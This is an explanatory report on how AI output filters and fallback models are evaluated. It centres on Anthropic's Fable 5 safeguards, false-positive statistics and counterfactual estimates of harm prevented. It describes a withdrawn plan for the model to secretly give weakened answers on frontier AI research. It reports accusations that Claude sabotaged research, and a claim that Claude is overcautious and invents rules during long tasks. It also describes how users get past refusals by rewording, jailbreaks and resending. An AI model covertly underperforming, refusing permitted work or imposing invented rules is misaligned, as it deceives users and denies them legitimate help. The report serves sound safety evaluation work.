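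On the next turn, developers should send back the visible text from both models but leave out the first model's private reasoning and any unfinished tool calls. They can choose fallback models only from a permitted list, which for Fable 5 includes Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. They must request the fallback in every call, because a blocked call without it returns only a refusal.

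When a flag causes a switch to another model, Anthropic sends later turns of that conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. This saves the delay and cost of an attempt that the filter would probably block again. But a student who asks one flagged biology question and then wants help with an essay may get the weaker model for both. The essay request produces no flag in the log because it never reaches the stronger model. In a system with several agents, only the agent that received the refusal switches models.

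### Claude Fable 5: one visible replacement and one hidden one

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation" (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. It also said that, in early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

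In tests described in the announcement, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to block flagged answers without a fallback, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. A customer with the fallback switched on could have received Opus 4.8's attempt at the same tasks. The tests therefore measured how well the classifiers withheld Fable 5's skills, not how much help a customer could have got.

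Anthropic treated a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, differently. It disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests on this subject, such as how to design the systems that train these models, without telling users. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* quotes three examples of the methods from the card. "Prompt modification" changes the text the model receives. "Steering vectors" are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. "Parameter-efficient fine-tuning" retrains a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

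AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected many of their complaints. Critics said that a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called a model that secretly gets less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Others feared for independent research, because academics benchmarking Fable 5 on such tasks might unknowingly measure the weakened version.

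Other objections concerned who gets to do AI research. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on building AI.

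Anthropic gave way late on June 10, the day after the launch, announcing that flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and apologizing for making "the wrong tradeoff". This addressed the objections to secrecy but not Howard's objection, because an open restriction preserves Anthropic's advantage just as well as a hidden one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

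Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the measures. An attacker who sees a notice after every flag can keep changing the wording until the notice disappears. Willison reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards must withstand such probing and take time to get right, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic also told reporters that it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in chips and language models, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

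The argument about probing is sound, but the figure of 0.03% understates the harm done by secrecy. Anyone who got a poor answer about training a model could now wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it, and had no way to check. The downside of openness may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. By September 2026, it listed frontier development among the categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives. That is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't show how many false positives the hidden version would have caused.

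The suspicion continued after the policy ended. KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* reported that on November 24, 2026, Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and Anthropic contractor, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to do this, and again called the hidden measures of June a mistake. He blamed part of the problem on Claude being too cautious, making up rules during long tasks and then following them too strictly.

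Anthropic's own tests make an innocent explanation plausible. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, a close relative of the public model Fable 5.2, stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research tasks. But Anthropic had also deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills. This time it did so during training and announced it publicly, and it says it doesn't secretly alter the model's answers. Such a limit triggers no flag or replacement, so a filter's log can't show how often it affects an answer.

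## How is a filter tested, and what do the published numbers show?

Developers and outside testers check filters in three ways. They can give the classifier examples that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless, and count its mistakes. They can send requests to the whole system, including the main model, the filter and the replacement, and judge the answers. Or they can record how often the filter acts on live traffic. These tests measure different things, so the same filter can stop one answer in 2,000 on one test and a third of the answers on another.

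### The classifier alone, on labelled examples

Testing the classifier alone takes little effort and is easy to repeat. It gives recall and the false-positive rate directly, because someone has already labeled which examples are harmful. Artificial Analysis compared classifiers this way in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them. It ran each classifier on the same 7,232 prompts. About 5,100 were real messages to a public chatbot, and the rest came from two smaller collections, one of them XSTest. Artificial Analysis tested only prompts and left the field for the AI's answer empty in classifiers that had one, so the results don't show how well any of these classifiers would work as an output filter.

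The main measure was F1, averaged over the three collections. F1 includes precision, so it changes with the share of harmful examples even when the classifier stays the same. The invented filter from earlier, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, would score 94 out of 100 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe. It would score 83 on the chatbot messages, of which about 7% are toxic, and 46 on the invented day's traffic, with 1% harmful drafts. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful for comparing settings, though both still depend on how difficult the examples are.

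Small test sets also can't measure a low false-positive rate. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would still flag none of the 250 prompts about one time in twelve. A perfect score therefore can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.05%. In live traffic, the first rate would produce 10,000 false flags per million harmless messages, and the second would produce 500.

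### When one draft in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and one draft in 10,000 is harmful. In a million drafts, it would give these results:

| | Harmful drafts | Harmless drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 500 | 595 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 999,400 | 999,405 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 595, or 16%. With π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

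precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When harm is this rare, precision depends mostly on how f compares with π. Better recall hardly helps, since a filter that caught all 100 harmful drafts would still have a precision of 17%. To reach 50% precision, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095%, or one harmless draft in 10,500. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would block about 10,000 harmless drafts, and its precision would fall below 1%.

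This filter stops 95 of the 100 harmful drafts and blocks one harmless draft in 2,000. That is a good trade if the harm is severe, even though the filter's precision is only 16%. Anyone who read the flagged drafts in the log would find that five out of six were harmless.

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a tester would need about 200,000 harmless drafts to see 100 false positives, and even then the estimate could be off by about a fifth. An easier way is to run the filter on live traffic, where its total flag rate is an upper limit on its false-positive rate, as in the month-long shadow test of Constitutional Classifiers++.

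### The whole system, with the filter on and off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from AI systems. By that definition, a classifier's score is only part of the evidence, because safeguards are judged by what users can get from the whole system. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles for rigorous evaluation, which together form a step-by-step plan. AISI reasons in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that clear problem statements and evaluation frameworks have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning. A follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument linking test results to the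 claim that a system is safe enough to use.

Testers have to be clear about which parts of the system were running. For example, OpenAI's 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on severe biological prompts is for the main model without the company's classifiers.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, compared a complete system with and without a filter. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes. The researchers used 970 prompts, made up of 720 labeled harmful in their source collections and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

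Jev was tested in two filters. The request filter blocked any prompt that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. The tiered filter blocked prompts rated 90% or above and let through those below 30%. For prompts in between, the main model wrote an answer, and Jev checked that answer without seeing the prompt.

| System | Harmful-labelled prompts answered (of 720) | Harmless prompts not answered (of 250) |
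|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 527 | 3 |
| Request filter | 17 | 27 |
| Tiered filter | 40 | 10 |

Screening requests accounts for the entire drop from 527 to 17. The output check did much less, blocking 13 of the 79 answers it reviewed. Without it, the tiered system would have answered 47 harmful-labelled prompts instead of 40 and left 4 harmless prompts unanswered instead of 10. One of the researchers read the 13 blocked answers and found seven harmful and six safe. One of the blocked answers was to a question about choking an opponent in judo.

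XSTest's safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, so the request filter would probably block far fewer than 27 in 250 ordinary requests. The harmful prompts also varied in difficulty. With the request filter on, the system answered 0.4% of the prompts from AdvBench, the larger of the two harmful sets, and 7.5% of those from XSTest. Testing only on AdvBench would therefore have given a failure rate nearly 20 times lower than testing only on XSTest.

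### What counting every answer as harmful hides

Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a prompt as answered if a response reached the user and contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. They acknowledge that a small model can respond to a harmful question with something useless or harmless, which this measure counts the same as a set of instructions.

To see how much this matters, one of them read a random 40 of the 527 answers the model gave without a filter and found that 34 were harmful. At that rate, about 450 of all the answers would be harmful, though a sample this small is also consistent with anything from roughly 370 to 490.

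The paper doesn't calculate how many harmful answers the request filter prevented, but its published counts allow an estimate. The filter blocked 698 of the 720 harmful-labelled prompts. Without the filter, the main model refused 193 of the 720, and with it, the model refused only five of those that got through. So the model would have refused 188 of the 698 blocked prompts anyway, and the filter prevented the other 510 answers. If the sample of 40 is representative, about 430 to 450 of those were harmful. The lower figure assumes that the 17 answers the model still gave were all harmful, which the manual check didn't cover. Reporting 698 blocks as 698 harmful answers prevented would overstate the effect by more than half.

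The tiered filter refused fewer harmless prompts than the request filter, but this doesn't by itself show the value of checking answers, because the choice of thresholds also affected the results. When the researchers raised the request filter's threshold until it left 10 harmless prompts unanswered, as the tiered filter did, the system answered 4.6% of the harmful-labelled prompts, compared with 5.6% for the tiered filter. Retuning all the tiered filter's thresholds reduced its percentage to 3.9%.

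These thresholds suited the prompts the researchers had used to choose them. In a further check, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of the harmless ones to go unanswered. When they tested those thresholds on the remaining prompts, 14% of the harmless ones went unanswered, and the version that had done best in the first group used no output check. The second group had only about 100 harmless prompts, so some of the gap between the groups could be chance, but a filter usually looks best on the data its developers used to tune it.

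### An output filter when the main model gets worse

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested an output filter on a problem that arises without any attacker tampering with the system. They found that AI models comply with harmful requests more often after reading a web page on the same subject, even when the page argues against the harmful act. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building.

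The team tested eight open models on 320 requests from a public collection of harmful behaviours. The models got no page, a page pasted into the prompt, a page they fetched while answering, or a page they fetched one turn before seeing the request. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. Llama Guard 3 then checked each answer together with its request, and the team treated every flagged answer as if a refusal had replaced it.

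| How the model got the page | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| Pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Fetched while answering | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Fetched one turn earlier | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

The filter stopped about 85% of the successful attacks when the model had no page, and about 89% when it fetched one while answering. The most harm still got through when the model fetched a page, because it wrote nearly twice as many harmful answers. A developer who knows only the filter's recall (the share of harmful answers it stops) can't predict how much harm will reach users, because that also depends on how often the main model produces harmful drafts. A change to the main model or its tools can raise the number of misses without any change to the filter.

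Every request in this test was harmful, so the high false-positive rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The false positives were harmless answers to those requests, such as a warning or a partial refusal. Another of the team's experiments suggests why there were so many. The researchers gave Llama Guard a request and a web page, with no answer to judge. It flagged 86.1% of the pairs when the request was harmful, and 35.0% when they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarize the same page. A filter that relies so heavily on the request will tend to flag harmless answers to harmful requests. The experiment doesn't explain why the false-positive rate rose when the models had a page.

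The differences between the filtered rates are less certain than the drop from 46.4% to 5.1%. The team had a second AI judge rescore about 800 answers, and in nearly 8% of cases it disagreed with GPT-4o about whether the attack had succeeded. That disagreement rate is higher than any of the filtered rates in the table.

Both studies counted a blocked answer as no answer or a refusal, so neither tested the risks of regeneration or fallback models. Anthropic takes the fallback into account for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. According to its *System Card* (2026), the classifiers fired consistently across all the cybersecurity capability tests, so the fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled the tasks. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion is reasonable for tasks like those in the tests, but it wouldn't hold for an attacker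 who could keep the classifiers from firing. Anthropic describes this as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

### Fable 5 and the choice of denominator

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If the average session had 20 requests, and one session in 20 had a single flag, the filter would flag only 0.25% of requests.

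Outside testers got much higher figures. DeepLearning.AI collected several of them in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, which combines ten tests. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report, describes a small test in which the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

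| What the testers counted | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|
| Sessions of ordinary use | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | about 8% |
| Long agent tasks | about 35% |
| Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These figures can all be correct. Most people's sessions don't touch on biology or hacking, while benchmark designers include a lot of science because it is difficult. The exam test shows this most clearly because it gives results by subject. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The overall figure of 36% depends on which eight subjects the tester chose, and a different selection could have given anything from 0% to 100%.

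The report used only 15 questions per subject. The filter clearly blocked a lot of school biology, since blocking all 15 questions suggests a true rate of at least 80%. The report also stresses that the filter blocked school biology more than virology, but the evidence for a real difference is weaker. All four unblocked questions were in virology, but if the true rates were equal, all four would still fall into the same subject about one time in ten.

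The filter also blocked none of the 15 exam questions on computer security, although Vals AI reported nearly 100% refusals in cybersecurity. The exam questions tested knowledge of concepts, while Anthropic had built the cybersecurity classifier to stop people from carrying out attacks. A refusal rate for cybersecurity therefore means little unless the tester also describes the questions.

Testers also had to decide how to score a refusal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

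None of these rates measures how much harm the filter missed. In the earlier example of a million drafts, the filter flags 595. If its recall dropped from 95% to zero, it would still flag about 500, all of them harmless. A week with fewer students revising for biology exams could produce a similar drop in flags, so an operator who watched only the flag rate could easily miss that the filter had stopped catching anything harmful.

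### Fewer flags, or better accuracy?

A developer can reduce flags without improving the classifier by raising the threshold. In the earlier table of thresholds, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts flags by 69% but triples the misses. Reporting only "69% fewer interventions" would make this change sound like progress.

The number of flags can also fall because the developer narrows the rules or users learn to avoid subjects that trigger the filter. Keeping a flagged conversation on the fallback model, as Anthropic does, stops its later turns from adding flags.

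The August 2026 update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. This was probably a real improvement, because the original classifier raised so many false alarms. But Anthropic gave no figure for either version's recall, the share of harmful content the classifier catches. It said the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, which could be true even if recall had fallen from 99% to 90%.

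In August, the 85% figure referred to the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the new model in September, uses it for the drop in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such requests. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't show it.

The September announcement has a similar problem with its cybersecurity figures. In one passage, Anthropic claims that its new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". In another, it tells users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so these are different quantities. Part of the drop also comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them.

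Whether the old blocks on these searches were false positives depends on the standard used, as with the question about protein. The system card counts only "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes them. The announcement counts flags on benign content, which would include many blocks on people trying to secure their own software. Allowing this work is a policy decision, and it may well be the right one, since defenders need it.

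A higher flag rate doesn't prove worse accuracy either, because a developer can set one of two equally accurate classifiers to be more cautious. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger less often on harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

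To show that accuracy has improved, a developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same drafts and have people judge the drafts by the same written rules. The judges need to read only the drafts on which the classifiers disagree, because the rest can't change the comparison. Suppose the old classifier flags 1,000 drafts, and the new one flags 150 of those and nothing else, which is an 85% cut. If the other 850 are all harmless, the new classifier has fewer false alarms and the same recall. If 40 of them are harmful, the new classifier spares 810 harmless drafts but lets through 40 harmful ones the old one would have stopped.

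## What does it mean to say that a filter prevented harm?

A filter prevented harm if users would have suffered more harm with it off than they did with it on. Statisticians call each user's results under these two conditions potential outcomes. The harm prevented is the total harm across all users with the filter off minus the total with it on. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out the basic difficulty for medical treatments, which is that nobody can observe more than one potential outcome for the same patient.

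### Four quantities under one name

Suppose a service has a filter for answers that encourage self-harm or give dangerous details about it. In one month, the filter blocks 100 harmful drafts. The main model wrote 60 of them in reply to first requests from 60 different people, and the other 40 when some of those people tried again. Ten of the 60 people eventually got one harmful answer each because the filter missed a later draft.

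Without the filter, all 60 people would have got a harmful answer straight away, and 20 of them would have asked for more and got a second, making 80 harmful answers. With the filter, 50 of the 60 got nothing harmful from the service, but 15 of those 50 found the same details elsewhere. One of the remaining 35 would have used the details to hurt themselves.

| What "harm prevented" can mean | Result |
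|---|---|
| Harmful drafts intercepted | 100 |
| Net fall in harmful answers delivered | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| People spared exposure | 60 − 10 − 15 = 35 |
| Injuries averted | 1 |

The operator can get the 100 from the log, once judges have read the drafts. The 70 also requires an estimate of what users would have asked without the filter. The 35 depends on what they did on other websites, and the 1 on what they would have done offline. Interceptions can outnumber the harmful answers that users would have received without the filter, as they do here, because blocking people makes some of them try again. Counting interceptions would therefore make a filter that provoked more retries look more successful.

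For weapons instructions, the number of blocked drafts is an even worse measure of the harm prevented. A filter could block thousands of these drafts in a year and prevent no deaths, because nobody would have built a weapon, or it could block a single draft that would have led to many deaths.

### What a blocked draft can show

When a filter blocks a finished draft, the operator has a record of both the draft and its replacement. The main model wrote the draft before the filter acted, so the draft is exactly what the user would have received on that turn. To find out whether the filter stopped a harmful answer, the operator needs only a reliable judge, not a comparison group of similar users as in a medical trial. The operator can then estimate the counterfactual harm rate, which is the rate of harmful answers that users would have received without the filter.

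The advantage lasts for only one turn. In the invented month, the 40 drafts written after retries would not have existed without the filter, because those users would already have had their answer. The first block in a conversation is therefore the clearest evidence, but even that doesn't show what the user would have asked next if the answer had gone through.

The replacement also affects later turns, especially if a different model writes it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user with suicidal thoughts keeps turning down suggestions to get help. On average, the chatbots urged the user to seek outside help in 55.5% of these replies, with individual chatbots ranging from 2.6% to 99.9%. Handing such a conversation to a fallback model could therefore change the advice the user gets for many turns.

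If the filter stops a streamed answer early, only a fragment remains, and a judge may not be able to tell whether a warning or an instruction was coming. If it blocks the request, there is no draft to judge. The operator can later have the main model finish the fragment or answer the request, but the model's output is partly random, so the result is only one of the answers the user might have received.

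### When a filter makes someone worse off

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the counterfactual comparative account, which it calls the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy. An action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Under this definition, the harm a filter prevents counts as a benefit, but the filter can also cause harm.

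Richens and colleagues turned the definition into a formula. U is a number for how well off a person is, a is the action taken, and ā is a default action to compare it with. For one person:

harm = max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

benefit = max(0, U(a) − U(ā))

Nobody can observe U(ā) for someone who received a, so the full formula uses a causal model to average over what might have happened. Taking the maximum with zero keeps one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Across a population, average benefit minus average harm equals the change in average well-being.

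Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but 10% of those given the second die when they would have lived untreated.

Two filters could differ in the same way. Suppose 50 of 100 vulnerable users would come to harm without a filter. One filter replaces dangerous answers with a sympathetic message, which saves 30 people and hurts nobody. The other replaces them with a curt refusal, which saves 40 people but drives 10 who would have been fine to hurt themselves. With either filter, 20 people come to harm. A developer who reported only the people saved would rank the curt filter higher.

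There is some evidence that refusals can hurt. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), researchers interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals about AI refusals. One professional expected that someone already feeling hopeless would take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me". One user described becoming angry and sad, as if losing a friend. Interviews with 16 people can't show how common such reactions are, and the study's 53 survey respondents rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones.

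### What a trial can't separate

Suppose that in a trial, 5 in 1,000 users came to harm without a filter and 3 in 1,000 with it. The net effect is 2 fewer people harmed per 1,000. But the filter may have saved two people and hurt nobody, or saved all five and hurt three others. We can't tell from the trial which happened, because each user was in only one of the groups.

Researchers can close this gap with a monotonicity assumption, which rules out effects in one direction. Here, they would assume that the filter never makes anyone worse off, which would mean it saved exactly two people per 1,000.

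In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study a system that gives an expert a shortened list of possible answers. They assume that an expert who picks the right answer from a longer list would also have picked it from a shorter one that includes it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when it leaves out the right answer and the expert would have picked that answer unaided. Researchers can count those cases from experts' unaided answers, without deploying the system.

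No experiment can verify this assumption, because it compares two outcomes for the same expert on the same case. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, that experts succeed at least as often with the shorter list. An experiment can test that, but the weaker assumption gives only a lower and an upper limit for the harm.

The assumption that a filter never causes harm is safe only when the filter replaces every flagged answer with a fixed refusal and we count harmful answers on that turn. A fixed refusal can't be a harmful answer, so the filter can't increase that count. The assumption fails if the model generates a new answer instead, because the filter can wrongly flag a harmless draft and then miss a harmful second one. It is also doubtful if we count injuries, since a refusal may itself cause distress.

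### Compared with what?

Richens and colleagues stress that the default action depends on the question. It might be giving a placebo when assessing a medicine, and it would be following standard practice when assessing medical negligence. A filter's developer also has to choose a default action.

Suppose the main model writes 100 harmful drafts. The current filter catches 90 and passes those requests to a fallback model, which gives a harmful answer to 20 of them. Users receive those 20 harmful answers and the 10 drafts the filter missed, for a total of 30. An older filter caught only 70 drafts but refused all 70 of those requests, so users also received 30 harmful answers.

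| Baseline | Harmful answers under the baseline | Harmful answers now | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Older filter | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Current filter, refusals only | 10 | 30 | −20 |

All three results are correct. The comparison with no filter helps the operator decide whether the service should have one, and the comparison with the older filter helps show whether the update made users safer. The last row shows how much safety the service loses by using the fallback, which the operator can weigh against the useful answers the fallback provides.

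Richens and colleagues define harm by starting with a system in use and asking what would have happened under the default. Straitouri and colleagues instead start with people working unaided and ask what the system would have changed, so that nobody has to be harmed by it first. The equivalent for filters is shadow mode, in which the filter runs but doesn't block anything. The ethical argument is reversed there, because users receive the harmful drafts.

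Sawant and Stensrud give a reason to keep the same baseline throughout. In their hypothetical example, tuberculosis patients have three options, and the possible outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for a sixth |

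At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The ranking is circular because it depends only on how many patients are better off, not on how much better off they are.

A developer could make the same mistake by comparing each new filter only with the previous one and counting the users who got a safer answer. After several apparent improvements, the latest filter could be worse for most users than the original. This can happen when judges grade answers by severity, but not when they label each answer only as harmful or harmless.

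Sawant and Stensrud instead favour giving each outcome a number and comparing the averages. This always produces a consistent ranking, and a trial can provide the averages without anyone knowing how the same person would have fared under each treatment. But the ranking depends on the numbers chosen. Strong antibiotics come out best on one reasonable-looking scale, while no treatment comes out best on another. A developer who reports a reduction in average severity therefore needs to publish the scale used.

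Even an unfiltered model may be an unrealistic baseline. If Anthropic would never have released Fable 5 without a filter, just as it held back Claude Mythos, the alternative to the filtered model was no Fable 5 at all. Compared with that, the filtered model could have prevented harm only by drawing people away from something more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a similar baseline when it defines "uplift" as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it.

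### What people do after a refusal

A blocked answer prevents an injury only if the user would have acted on it and doesn't get the same help another way. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users do after a refusal, using public logs of conversations with AI models, most from 2023 to 2025. Models sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message, and included only prompts that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky.

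Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would have exaggerated the effect for some models, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway. For one model, the difference shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment.

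Many users who continued after a refusal still wanted the same thing. Excluding empty messages, 58% of follow-ups to a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics. When the model had answered, only 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics. In one model's data, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which made the model respond again and often produce what it had just refused.

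*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict et al., 2026) found something similar in requests for stories, many of them sexually explicit. For sensitive requests, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. For the average user, about 36% of these resends got past the refusal. Users who tried both the old conversation and a new one succeeded 7% of the time in the old one and 28% in the new one. An operator who examines each conversation separately would therefore miss many successful retries and count those users as spared from harm.

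Both studies concern refusals written by the main model, not blocks by an output filter, and their users include many enthusiasts and testers. Someone who wants an explicit story may be more or less persistent than someone who wants a weapon. The logs end when the user leaves, so they don't record whether that person gave up, searched the web or opened another chatbot.

Anthropic's misuse report shows why it matters whether attackers switch to other models. It describes serious damage, including the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency by hackers who used AI throughout their operations. In the hacking cases, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards on those two models may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have used the other models instead.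 If they switched, Fable's filter kept them from misusing Fable but didn't prevent the attacks. Fable 5 was also available for less than three of the roughly nine months the report covers, and Anthropic says the report's cases are not typical of misuse.

Intention is even harder to infer, and a filter has only the conversation to infer it from. A professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* explained that clinicians assess suicide risk by asking about the person's plan, intent and means.

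### Estimating damage from attackers' time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to link an AI's answers to actual damage. They describe a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their central idea is that safeguards work by slowing attackers down, and that many attackers will give up if success takes too long.

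Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get them answered, and the developer records how long each tester takes and adds time for obstacles such as account bans. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change only p(t). If the requests for 10 days of work take 20 days of evasion, an attacker needs 30 days to reach the chance of success that an unguarded assistant would give in 10.

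In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year. Half of them give up after 30 days and half after 90, and the safeguards triple the time everything takes.

| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.12 |

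The safeguards prevent 0.48 successful attacks a year, or about one every two years, compared with an unguarded assistant. The guarded assistant still adds 0.06 successful attacks a year compared with having no assistant at all. Clymer and colleagues use the second comparison because their safety case has to show that the risk the assistant adds is below an acceptable level.

Most of the inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic, because the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances without AI all come from expert judgement. The assumption about patience alone makes a large difference. The safeguards in the example would prevent 0.16 successful attempts a year if every attacker gave up after 30 days, and 0.80 if every attacker persisted for 90 days.

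Developers can measure evasion time better than the other inputs, but it is still uncertain. The attackers who tested Constitutional Classifiers++ needed 30 hours, or about four eight-hour days, to find the one serious vulnerability they reported, but together they spent about 217 such days on testing. Needing four days would barely slow an attacker who had 90 to spare, but needing 217 would stop them. If somebody published a working method, the next attacker could need almost no time.

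Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. Conservative assumptions are sensible in a safety case, but they can inflate an estimate of harm prevented. If experts cautiously assume 20 attempts a year and the true number is 2, the safeguards prevent 0.048 successes, a tenth of the calculated figure.

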